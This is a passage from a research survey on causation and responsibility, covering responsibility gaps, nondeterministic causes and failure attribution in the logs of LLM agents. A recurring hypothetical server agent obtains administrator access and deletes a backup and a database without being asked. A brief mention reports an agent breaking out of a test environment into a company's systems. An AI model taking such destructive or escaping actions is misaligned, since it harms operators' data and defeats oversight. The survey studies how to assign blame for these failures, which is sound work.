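Unlike most theorists, Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, even though Suzy's rock arrived first. Halpern's definition singles out Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, but Billy did not choose to miss. They compare the case to one in which two assassins shoot at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Which bullet arrives first is a matter of physics, and they say both assassins would be morally and legally responsible.

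Beckers argues that the slower assassin did not cause the death and is not responsible for it, though his act is still blameworthy. Homicide law sometimes makes the same distinction, as in *S v Mokgethi*, where the gunman's choice was as bad as a murderer's but he was convicted only of attempted murder. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "responsible" refers to the choice or to the result.

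The two views give different answers for the seven-step log. Suppose one agent carries out steps 1 to 6 and another would run the wipe at step 7 whatever happened. They could have saved the data together but not alone, so each has a share of 1/2 by Baier and colleagues' causal measure. The second agent destroyed nothing, and it is not responsible for the loss under Beckers's definition. A company deciding whether to keep using the second agent might still prefer the equal shares, since that agent was just as ready to destroy the data.

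Baier and colleagues consider only games in which players never forget what they did or knew, so their analysis does not cover the agent that lost track of step 4 before reaching step 6.

### Harms that nobody could have prevented alone

If an agent is responsible only when it could have guaranteed a better outcome, there may be no responsible agent, which researchers call a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies groups in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing the earlier choices. In its definition, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if, given those earlier choices, it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the later agents did.

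In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition in which each team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. They arrive in red, white and blue, and the judges disqualify them. If they chose independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, which lets each blame the other. If Ann chose last, she could always have matched one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

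Changing the order does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the prisoner dies. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board.

Baier and colleagues can check whether a group is responsible in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov instead describe the rules by a compact formula. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules can ever produce diffusion is Π₂-complete, and that deciding whether it can ever produce a gap is Π₃-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Checking for both at once is, unexpectedly, only Π₂-complete.

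A remedy for gaps is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. In Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, two factories each have enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river, and factory A decides first. If A pollutes, the fish die and nobody is responsible, since B could have killed them anyway. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is accountable. They prove that with n agents, responsibility of some order up to n always falls on somebody. (This requires that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm.)

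This idea gives a good answer for the seven-step log, which Jiang and Naumov did not consider. Suppose three different agents delete the backup at step 4, delete the database at step 6 and wipe the disk at step 7. Neither of the first two could have guaranteed the data's survival, because the third could still wipe the disk, and the third had nothing left to save. This leaves a responsibility gap. But if either deletion had not happened, the third agent could have saved the data and would have been responsible for wiping it. The first two agents are therefore second-order responsible, and the third is not. This matches the causal chain, which contains both deletions but not the wipe.

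When one agent takes all seven steps, this kind of gap does not arise, because that agent could have refrained from all of them. Splitting a task among several agents can therefore create a gap even when the log of actions stays the same.

The requirement that an agent could have done otherwise is disputed. Jiang and Naumov take it from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle to reject it. Frankfurt imagined a man who decides for his own reasons to do something that another person would have forced him to do if he had hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Beckers's definition departs less from the principle than Frankfurt does. Under it, agents can be responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented, provided that they had another action that would not have caused those outcomes.

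### Whether an AI agent can meet the epistemic condition

Beckers designed his definition for AI systems, and it requires only a choice among actions and probabilities for their outcomes. Software that plans by estimating these probabilities represents them more explicitly than most people do. If an agent writes "next I will delete the database" before step 4, that is also good evidence that its p was high. Beckers adds that an AI system could use the definition to choose actions, trying to avoid becoming responsible for harm.

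One objection is that many AI agents have no explicit list of probabilities. An investigator would have to infer them from the agent's written plans, or from what it says it expects when put back in the same position. Neither method shows for certain which expectations, if any, produced the original choice. People's beliefs are also hard to establish after the event, and courts infer them from conduct, but this works less well for an agent without a long record of conduct in similar situations.

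A more serious problem is that ignorance reduces an agent's responsibility under this definition. An agent that never considers the risk to the database has a p of 0 at step 4, so a developer could make an agent less responsible by building it to predict less. Using the beliefs that the agent should have had, as Chockler and Halpern suggest for liability, would fix this. But someone would then have to decide what those beliefs are, and the developer, not the agent, may be at fault if the agent lacks them.

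The probabilities also don't capture whether the agent understands that the outcome is bad. Beckers's abstract describes the epistemic condition as awareness of an action's possible moral consequences, but the formal version tests only whether the agent expected the outcome. A simple program that predicts data loss as accurately as a person would pass this test even if it had no idea why the loss matters. Beckers can reply that responsibility in his sense is weaker than blame, which would need further conditions about harm and possibly intention. Baier and colleagues require more from the start, since their players must be able to plan and act intentionally.

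An AI agent can therefore meet Beckers's formal condition, at least if its expectations can be measured. It is much less clear that the agent can be responsible in the sense that justifies blame. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to the agents' owners and manufacturers. They also note that denying AI systems moral agency creates a responsibility gap for their decisions.

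Second-order responsibility is one way to fill that gap. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a conference paper goes unreviewed because nobody was assigned to it, and the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. Likewise, a company that lets an AI agent delete databases without assigning a person to approve the deletions may be responsible for the fact that there is no one to hold accountable, even if nobody there foresaw step 6.

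## Chance outcomes, gradual change and new counterfactual tests, 2024 to 2026

The causal chain assumes that a logged action has one definite result, and that every change happens at the moment of some action. Both assumptions often fail in real logs. A deletion command may fail without an error, and a disk may fill up hours after an agent starts the job that fills it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extended the logic of actions to cover such cases. They also proposed new counterfactual tests, partly to answer the complaint that the chain only compares the states before and after an action.

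### Actions with uncertain results

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, split every action into the agent's choice and the environment's reaction. The reaction determines how the action turns out, and the agent does not control it and may not see it. Every action the agent is able to take has at least one available reaction, so the environment can affect the result but cannot stop the agent from acting.

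The usual search for causes works unchanged if the log records the reactions as well as the actions. The new definitions are for logs that record only what the agent did.

In the paper's example, a robot starts at a base and can move along a row of three more locations, A, B and C. Locations A and B are risky, which means that moving there may make the robot vulnerable. Once vulnerable, it stays vulnerable. The log shows that the robot communicated from the base and then moved to A, B and C, and at the end it is vulnerable. Four runs fit the recorded actions:

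| Move to A | Move to B | Vulnerable at the end | Causes in this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | yes | move to A |
| harmful | harmless | yes | move to A |
| harmless | harmful | yes | moves to A and B |
| harmless | harmless | no | none |

In the third run, the move to B directly caused the damage, but the robot could reach B only from A, so the move to A is an indirect cause. The fourth run cannot be the one that actually happened, because the robot did become vulnerable.

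Let α be the recorded sequence of agent actions, β one of those actions, t its position in the log and φ the effect. Do(α, S0, s) means that carrying out α from the initial situation S0 can lead to situation s, and e stands for a reaction. The two definitions are:

- β possibly causes φ if ∃s (Do(α, S0, s) ∧ φ(s) ∧ ∃e Causes(β(e), t, φ, s)). In at least one run that ends with the effect, β together with its reaction is a cause.
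- β certainly causes φ if ∀s (Do(α, S0, s) ∧ φ(s) → ∃e Causes(β(e), t, φ, s)). The same is true in every run that ends with the effect.

The move to A is therefore certainly a cause of the robot's vulnerability. The move to B is possibly a cause. The communication and the move to C are not possible causes.

The certainty in "certainly" comes from having seen the effect, which rules out the fourth run. When the robot moved to A, harm was not inevitable, and it might have reached C unharmed. To judge whether the move was reckless, an investigator would need the probability of harm, which these definitions do not include.

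The definitions also test one action at a time, which can hide something the investigator knows. Suppose a server agent obtains administrator access, runs a command to delete the backup, repeats it in case it failed, and then deletes the database. The command sometimes fails without an error, and it does nothing if the backup is already gone. Whichever attempt deleted the backup is a cause of the data loss, and the other is not. Each attempt is therefore possibly a cause and neither is certainly one, although one of them must have been. The investigator can use the same logic to ask whether at least one of the two attempts was a cause in every run, but has to think of that question.

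When the log does include the reactions, Khan and colleagues treat the agent's action and the reaction to it together as the cause. They do not treat the reaction alone as a cause, though they consider doing so for cases where an effect can come about only through certain reactions. They ask whether blaming nature would be reasonable in such cases, but leave the question to philosophers.

Checking every run separately soon becomes impractical. In 2024 Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues, in *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains*, had defined possible and certain causes, but their method of reasoning considered every run. Twenty actions with two possible results each allow more than a million runs. The 2025 paper instead extends regression so that it shortens the log by one action at a time. An action b is a cause of the effect after the last action a in one of three cases:

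1. b is a itself, and it turned the effect from false to true.
2. The effect was true before a and stayed true, and b was already a cause of it.
3. a turned the effect from false to true, and b is a cause of the earlier condition that a was possible and would bring the effect about.

Repeating this step reduces a question about the whole log to one about the facts at its start. It also produces shorter formulas than the 2024 method. The researchers had not yet written a program for it, but thought the existing program for causal chains could be extended with some effort.

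### What an agent can learn about uncertain results

These definitions assume that somebody has observed the effect. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers a robot that does not know whether it has become vulnerable. It knows that exactly one of the locations A and B is risky, but not which. The risky one is B, and moving there made the robot vulnerable.

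After moving to C, the robot has four possibilities to consider, because either A or B may be the risky location and moving there may or may not have done harm. It knows that the communication and the move to C were not causes. If it is vulnerable, it also knows that the move to A was a cause, either because A was risky or because it had to pass through A to reach B. It does not know whether the move to B was a cause.

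The robot's first check shows that it is vulnerable, which leaves two possibilities and confirms that the move to A was a cause. A second check settles the question by showing that B is the risky location, so the move to B was also a cause.

Khan and Lespérance's earlier account also let an agent learn causes by checking, but the agent's uncertainty came from facts that were unknown when the log began. Here the agent can also lose knowledge by acting. The robot knew it was not vulnerable before it left the base, but it no longer knew this after moving to A. An agent that checked the result of each uncertain command immediately would leave a log consistent with far fewer possible runs.

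### Chance in what would have happened

Another kind of uncertainty is about what would have happened if an action had been different. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) represents this with structural equations that can allow several values for a variable instead of fixing one. After an intervention, a variable keeps its actual value if its inputs are unchanged, and otherwise can take any value its equation allows.

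An effect then depends counterfactually on an action if the effect *might* not have occurred had the action been different. In ordinary models, where everything has only one possible result, this is the but-for test.

The change matters for the seven-step server log. Suppose the disk wipe at step 7 sometimes fails when the disk still holds data. Without step 6, the wipe might have failed and left the database intact. The loss therefore depends on step 6, and preemption causes no difficulty. Even a one-in-a-million chance of failure is enough, because these models also record only what is possible, not how likely it is.

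Khan and colleagues call an action possibly a cause when the log does not show which run took place. Beckers's "might" instead refers to uncertainty about the run that would have replaced the actual one, even if the actual run is fully known.

If the wipe always works, the loss no longer depends on step 6, so Beckers needs a further idea, which he explains with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Beckers simplifies the model by removing the link from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle now shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise chance determines whether it shatters. In this model the bottle might have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because nothing leads from it to the bottle.

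Each removal of a link must cut one variable off from another completely and keep every dependence in the original model, and it should create as few new dependences as possible. For Beckers, an actual cause is anything that the effect depends on in some model simplified in this way.

The verdicts are almost identical to those of Beckers's earlier definition, but the justification is new and does not rely on matching people's judgements about examples. A causal model is usually just the simplest one that fits the evidence so far, and a simplified version of it allows more outcomes. Someone unsure of the model should therefore treat the simplified versions as still plausible, though less so the more they leave out, and should care about what depends on what in them. This is a good reason to ignore the wipe if nobody has tested it, but a weaker one if the wipe has worked a thousand times, because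 an investigator would then have little doubt about what it would have done.

### The shortest opening stretch

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, keep the logic of actions and definite results, but return to the but-for test almost unchanged. Instead of removing one action, they remove an opening stretch of the log, meaning an unbroken series of actions from its start. The cause is the shortest opening stretch that meets two conditions:

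1. The effect is true at the end of the stretch and at every later point in the log.
2. Without the stretch, the effect is false at the end of what remains.

To find what remains, the investigator goes through the later actions in order and skips any that have become impossible.

In one example, an agent picks up object C, drops it and then picks up object D. Dropping an object breaks it, and the effect is that C is broken. The cause is the sequence "pick up C, drop C", because C is broken from then on and would be whole if the agent had only picked up D. The definition excludes the third action, picking up D, because it is redundant.

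However, it can leave out actions only at the end of the log. The data loss first occurs at step 6, so no shorter stretch of the server log meets the first condition. This is why the cause found earlier includes all six steps, even the report.

Adding the wipe at step 7 makes the cause longer. Steps 1 to 6 still meet the first condition, but without them the wipe would destroy both copies. Only the full seven steps meet both conditions, so the wipe is now part of the cause even though it destroyed nothing. The causal chain always lies inside the stretch, because the stretch has to reach the primary cause and every indirect cause comes earlier.

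The result can be stranger when the competing action needs preparation. Suppose the agent has to load the wiping tool at step 7 and runs it at step 8. Removing steps 1 to 6 leaves both steps in place, and the data are lost. Removing steps 1 to 7 leaves only step 8, which is impossible because the tool has not been loaded, so the data survive. The cause is therefore steps 1 to 7, which include loading the tool but not running it, even though neither action contributed to the loss.

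Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition has trouble with effects that have alternatives and with actions that interleave. In the earlier example, an agent picks up C and then D when holding either one is enough. Under their definition, both actions together are the cause. They explain that a counterfactual definition of this kind ignores the order of competing actions and includes all of them. They consider the odd result an artifact of the example and not proof that one formalism is better than another.

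That defence is partly convincing for the two objects, since Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same answer for two redundant erasure marks. It does not help with the six-step log, which contains no alternatives or competing actions. The report is part of the cause there only because the stretch has to be unbroken. The definition is simple, though, and needs neither frozen variables nor a backward search.

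Liu and Belle also define a cause without using a log, as a minimal sequence of actions that would make the effect true from the starting state. If "minimal" means shortest, the cause in the server example is three actions (obtaining access and deleting each of the two copies), or the wipe alone if the agent has a wiping tool that needs no preparation. This definition can't show what happened, but a company could use it to find how few actions its agent would need to cause a total loss.

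### A temperature that rises between actions

Khan and colleagues devote most of their 2026 paper to gradual change. Its main example is a version of their power plant in which the core heats up over time.

In this version, actions affect the temperature only by changing the condition of the plant, which determines how fast the core heats up. The temperature rises by 35 degrees per second with a ruptured pipe alone, by 55 with a failed cooling system alone, and by 100 with both faults. With neither fault, it stays constant. The effect to be explained is a temperature of at least 1,000 degrees.

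| Time in seconds | Event | Temperature at that moment | Degrees per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | the cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | someone fixes the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The temperature reached 1,000 at 22 seconds, when nobody was doing anything. Two simple ways of picking the cause fail to give a sensible answer here. An investigator who compared the plant just after each action would find the effect false after the radiation reading and true after the repair, and would name the repair as the primary cause. One who chose the last action before the threshold was reached would name the radiation reading.

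Khan and colleagues find the cause in three steps:

1. Find the earliest stage of the log by whose end the effect was true, provided that it stayed true in all later stages. Here this is the stage from 20 to 26 seconds.
2. Find the condition that determined the rate of heating during that stage. Here the pipe was ruptured and the cooling system had failed.
3. Find the primary cause of that condition, using the ordinary definition. The cooling failure at 15 seconds completed the combination, and the combination lasted through the stage in question.

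The cooling failure is therefore the primary cause of the overheating. The radiation reading is irrelevant because it did not change the plant's condition.

The rupture heated the core by 350 degrees before the cooling failed, and without it the core could not have reached 1,000 degrees by 22 seconds. It is not the primary cause, however, because it did not complete the combination. If the cooling system had failed first, the rupture would have completed the combination and been the primary cause. The account does not yet define indirect causes for gradual effects, so it does not count the rupture as a cause of any kind in the original log. An investigator would need that definition before using the account on a plant, or on a server where two jobs fill a disk together.

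There may also be no primary cause. If the pipe was already ruptured when the log began, the temperature could reach 1,000 within 30 seconds with no relevant action in the log.

The definition gives a worse answer if the repair comes earlier, a case the paper does not discuss. Suppose someone fixes the pipe at 21 seconds, when the core is at 900 degrees, and measures the radiation again at 26. After the repair the core heats up by only 55 degrees per second, but it still passes 1,000 less than two seconds later and reaches 1,175 by the end. During the decisive stage, the cooling system has failed and the pipe is intact. The repair completed this combination, so under the definition it is the primary cause of the overheating, even though it slowed the heating.

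The problem comes from describing the plant by mutually exclusive combinations. "Cooling failed, pipe intact" counts as a new condition, even though the cooling failure that heats the core had been present since 15 seconds. The repaired backup was a cause of the data loss for a different reason, which is that a later deletion needed it. Both results attribute a harm to an action that worked against it.

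### Removing the preempted actions as well

The definition of gradual causes does not include a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so Khan and colleagues add a counterfactual check. The ordinary but-for test fails when one action preempts another, so their modified version also removes the competing actions.

The investigator replaces the primary cause with an action that does nothing, at the same point in the log, and looks for a primary cause in the new log. If there is one, it must have been preempted in the original, so the investigator replaces it as well and continues until no primary cause is left. The result is called the defused situation.

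On the seven-step server log, the same procedure would first replace step 6. The wipe at step 7 would then become the primary cause, and replacing it too would save the data. In a log of sudden changes, preempted actions always come after the primary cause. When change is gradual, they can also come before it, because without the primary cause an earlier condition may last longer and produce the effect on its own.

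In the power plant example, only one replacement is needed. Without the cooling failure, the ruptured pipe heats the core by 35 degrees per second from 5 to 26 seconds. This adds 735 degrees to the initial −50, so the core ends at 685 degrees and the effect does not occur. The ordinary but-for test gives the same result, because no other action in the log would have taken the core to 1,000.

Khan and colleagues prove that the effect is always absent from the defused situation, provided that no condition that heats the core was present at the start and that the remaining actions are still possible. This is because if the effect were still true, some action must have brought it about, and the procedure would already have replaced that action.

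The requirement that actions be possible leaves a gap. Suppose that at 26 seconds someone had repaired the cooling system instead of the pipe. Nobody can repair a cooling system that has not failed, so replacing the cooling failure with another action makes the rest of the log impossible, and the theorem then holds without establishing anything about the temperature. Khan and Soutchanski had abandoned an earlier counterfactual test partly because it treated an impossible log as evidence of dependence. In this case the investigator can drop the cooling repair and calculate the temperature, which is again 685.

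The 2026 paper presents the theorem as a way to justify a definition without relying only on examples. Researchers often adjust a definition to fit a few textbook cases, then have to adjust it again when someone finds a case it doesn't fit. But Khan and colleagues caution that the theorem does not prove their definition correct. The effect would disappear in the same way if they had defined the cause as the last action in the log that is not a do-nothing replacement.

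The power plant shows why, because that rule makes the repair at 26 seconds the cause of the overheating. Replacing the repair leaves the temperature at 1,400, so the investigator then replaces the radiation reading, which changes nothing, and then the cooling failure, which lowers the temperature to 685. The repair therefore passes the test, although the cooling failure made the difference.

The early repair at 21 seconds passes in the same way under the paper's own definition. Replacing it with an action that does nothing raises the core's final temperature from 1,175 to 1,400 degrees. The cooling failure is then the primary cause in the new log, and replacing it as well brings the final temperature down to 685 degrees. A stricter test would also require that removing the primary cause alone never makes the effect worse. The cooling failure in the original log meets that requirement, but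 the early repair does not.

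## Finding the responsible step in the logs of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The accounts so far require someone to write rules for what each action needs and what it changes. Logs of language-model agents don't include such rules. A typical log of a failed run contains a task, some of the model's reasoning, web searches, commands and their output, and a wrong answer. Researchers call the search for the step that made the run fail "failure attribution". They usually give the log to a person or to another language model, known as a judge, and ask which step went wrong.

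Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that much of the later work uses. A mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that mistake replaced by a correct action, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. The step with the earliest decisive error is the decisive step, and the agent that made the error is the responsible agent.

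Which step counts as decisive depends on how the later steps are treated when a mistake is corrected. If every agent acts correctly after the corrected step, the task succeeds unless it was already beyond saving. Almost any mistake made while the task could still be saved is then decisive, and the decisive step is the first of them. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the investigator instead corrects one step and lets the run continue from there, so a later mistake can still make it fail.

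Three experts read the logs in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, and labeled them. Their guidelines required them to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of its steps, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. The most serious mistake need not be the earliest decisive one, so a label can differ from the step that the formula would select.

### The decisive step in the server log

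The primary cause of the data loss in the server log is step 6, with or without the disk wipe at step 7. In the six-step log, the decisive step depends on what happens after the correction:

| After the correction | Decisive step |
|---|---|
| the agent makes no more mistakes | 1 |
| the later actions stay as they were, where still possible | 3, or 4 if the agent was entitled to its access |
| the agent continues and chooses again | depends on the agent |

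The first row follows Zhang and colleagues' wording. If the agent leaves the backup alone at step 1 and makes no mistakes afterwards, the data survive, so the decisive step is a deletion that the agent reversed one step later. The second row uses the strike-out rule with a preference for the earliest step.

Adding the disk wipe at step 7 does not change the first row, because an agent that makes no mistakes would not run the wipe. But the second row no longer has an answer, because no single correction saves the data if the wipe still follows.

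The decisive step is the first point at which a correction would have been enough to prevent the failure, which helps a developer decide what to fix. The primary cause is the action that completed the harm. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing how errors spread through a log, includes an example from the Who&When benchmark. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system outputs the resulting count at step 19. The benchmark labels step 16 as the decisive step. The primary cause is step 19 if the effect is that the system has given a wrong answer, but presumably step 16 if the effect is that the system's count is wrong.

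### Mistakes that the agent corrects

Later benchmarks treat reversed mistakes differently. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is still unrepaired at the end of the run. This resembles Khan and Soutchanski's requirement that an effect last to the end of the log, except that here the mistake must last.

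At step 73 of one log, an agent planning a trip reads a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks repeat the wrong figure. One correction fixes the budget for food and activities but not the hotel total, so step 73 is still the root cause.

In the server log, this definition excludes step 1 because step 2 repaired it. The root cause is step 4, or step 3 if the agent should not have obtained access. Step 2 cannot be the root cause because it was not a mistake, so the definition avoids the odd result that a repair helped to cause the loss. Unlike the causal chain, however, the definition requires someone to judge which actions were mistakes.

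A decisive error does not always lead to failure. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, some agents correct such an error and complete the task. The study measures how many steps they need to get back on course. A benchmark of only failed runs leaves out these cases, so it cannot show how often a given kind of mistake turns out to be harmless.

### How accurate the judges are

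The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, most of them teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method for naming the responsible agent gave GPT-4o the whole log and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the responsible step gave GPT-4o the log one step at a time and was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, GPT-4o found the right step less often with the whole log than random guessing would.

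Accuracy on the same dataset has since improved. *FALAT* (Rafi, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps depended on which, and reports 46.0% step accuracy on the shorter logs and 29.1% on the longer ones. Some newer benchmarks are harder. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels 170 failed runs across 11 kinds of task, including customer service and incident management. On the customer-service runs, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a best single-pass score of 0.414 out of 1, by Claude Opus 4.8.

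Much of the difficulty seems to come from the length of the logs. The 1,140 logs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and the root cause typically comes 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the method of Rafi and colleagues found the exact step in 2.8% of these logs, and the benchmark's own method found it in 24.1%. With the best of five models, the benchmark's method found it in 31.5% of a 200-log subset. The tasks also differ from those in Who&When, so length may not explain the whole gap in accuracy between the two benchmarks.

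Human annotators often disagree about which step is responsible. When two annotators labelled the same log in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements, but many of these logs may have no single correct step.

Some of the difficulty comes from judges that stop reading the logs too early. Raj and colleagues built a test from 50 failed runs with a median log length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Repeatedly prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it had not yet read raised its score for identifying the kind of error from 0.471 to 0.608. On the shorter Who&When logs, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, because it had already read nearly all of the material and further prompting often made it change a correct answer.

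Finding the responsible step is a practical problem. Raj and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agent did, and later readings revealed evidence that earlier ones had missed.

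### Errors that researchers plant

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 logs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The location of the inserted error is therefore known in every log.

A planted error can leave traces unrelated to why the run failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot compare a step with earlier ones. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of logs. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped at the planted error because of how the builders resumed the run. Judges trained on these logs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99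 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

In another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the errors that agents made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find the cause of a real incident.

### Measuring where the agent lost the task

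Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the judge's opinion with an experiment. They rebuilt the state of the agent's environment after a given step, restarted the agent from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. Let V(t) be the agent's chance of success after step t, and V(0) its chance at the start. Each step's share of responsibility is then

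(V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0).

In a failed run, the shares add up to 1. A step that raises the agent's chance of success has a negative share. Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in that chance, so it may not be the earliest mistake. They also look for a point of no return, after which the chance of success stays below a small threshold.

The measure suits a log with reversals. Suppose restarts of the server agent gave these chances that the data survive (the figures are invented):

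| After step | Chance that the data survive | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| start | 80% | |
| 1, delete the backup | 60% | 25% |
| 2, restore it | 80% | −25% |
| 3, obtain access | 60% | 25% |
| 4, delete the backup again | 20% | 50% |
| 5, send the report | 20% | 0% |
| 6, delete the database | 0% | 25% |

Restoring the backup exactly cancels the first deletion, and the report contributes nothing. Step 4 is the decisive step. Although step 6 destroyed the last copy, it gets only the remaining share of responsibility.

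The result depends on the agent's habits as well as on the log. If this agent always deleted the database once the backup was gone, the chance of success after step 4 would be zero, and so would step 6's share. If it always ended by wiping the disk, the chance would be zero from the start and there would be nothing to divide among the steps. Shen and colleagues call a task with almost no chance of success at the start "doomed" and do not look for a cause. Preemption is therefore still a problem when the competing action is the agent's own and certain to happen.

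Shen and colleagues ran their tests on software-repair tasks with automatic checks for success. For one agent, they measured 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run, and asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models named. Two of the models also reported a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs. A human annotator and an Anthropic model rarely made that error, but about half or more of the steps they named and the researchers tested also showed no drop in the chance of success.

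The judges may still have been right about what counted as a mistake, because an agent that often makes a certain error and often recovers from it is only slightly less likely to succeed after making it again. But restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step chosen by a judge did not help.

### What a replay can show

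A replay must start the agent from the same state as in the original run, which can be difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 intermediate states of a task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

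The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem. They recommend comparing restored runs with the original before drawing conclusions from edited ones. Several methods rerun agents from an intermediate point, but they found no measurement of this kind reported for any of the methods they examined.

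Restoring a state exactly may be impossible. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. Companies that run models on their own servers may not let a customer reproduce an output exactly. In these cases, an investigator can only compare many reruns with a change against many reruns without one. A single rerun proves little because, with the invented figures above, one in five reruns from the end of step 4 would save the data even if the investigator changed nothing.

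The log left open whether the server agent deleted the backup at step 4 because of its earlier actions, but replays can show this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the state of the environment from the history that the agent sees. An investigator can keep the files as they were after step 3 and remove steps 1 and 2 from the agent's history. This combination is realistic because the backup had been restored. If the agent still usually deletes the backup, its memory of the first deletion made little difference. Removing step 4 from the history in the same way would be misleading, because the agent would then find the backup missing when its history indicates that it is present.

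Even so, replays mostly show what the agent tends to do. If 70% of reruns without step 4 save the data, avoiding step 4 would have given the company a 70% chance of keeping them, but this does not show whether the data would have survived in the original run. Reusing the original random numbers does not solve the problem, because changing a step also changes the text that the model reads, and the same random numbers may then produce different words. Under Beckers's 2025 definition, the loss depends on step 4 if the data might have survived without it, and a few successful reruns can establish that.

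### Failures with several causes

Some failures have no single decisive step, because they needed two mistakes or because either of two mistakes would have caused them. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies actual causality to teams of agents that write software. It divides the agents' intermediate outputs, such as the design or the choice of programming language, into separate features, introduces realistic errors into them and tests whether the final code still works. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language affected the result only when another feature also changed. Correcting the three most important features repaired 73.6% of failures.

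Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go furthest in joining the formal accounts to agents' logs. In their system, every message between agents carries a signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of the change it is meant to bring about. After a harm, the system assesses each message in three stages:

1. A message stays under consideration only if its intended change really happened and an unbroken path leads from it to the harm.
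2. The system grades the remaining messages using Halpern's 2015 definition. If X is a smallest set of messages that together count as a cause, and W is the set of variables that the test holds fixed, the grade is 1/(|X| + |W|). An agent receives the highest grade of any of its messages.
3. The system reruns the case without the supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

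The disk wipe at step 7 would not pass the first stage, because there was no data left for it to destroy. Step 1 would presumably not pass either, since the restoration had reversed its effect before the loss. Each of two redundant erasure marks would get 1/2, the same as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The system also records duties, so it can report separately whether an agent broke a rule and whether the agent affected the outcome.

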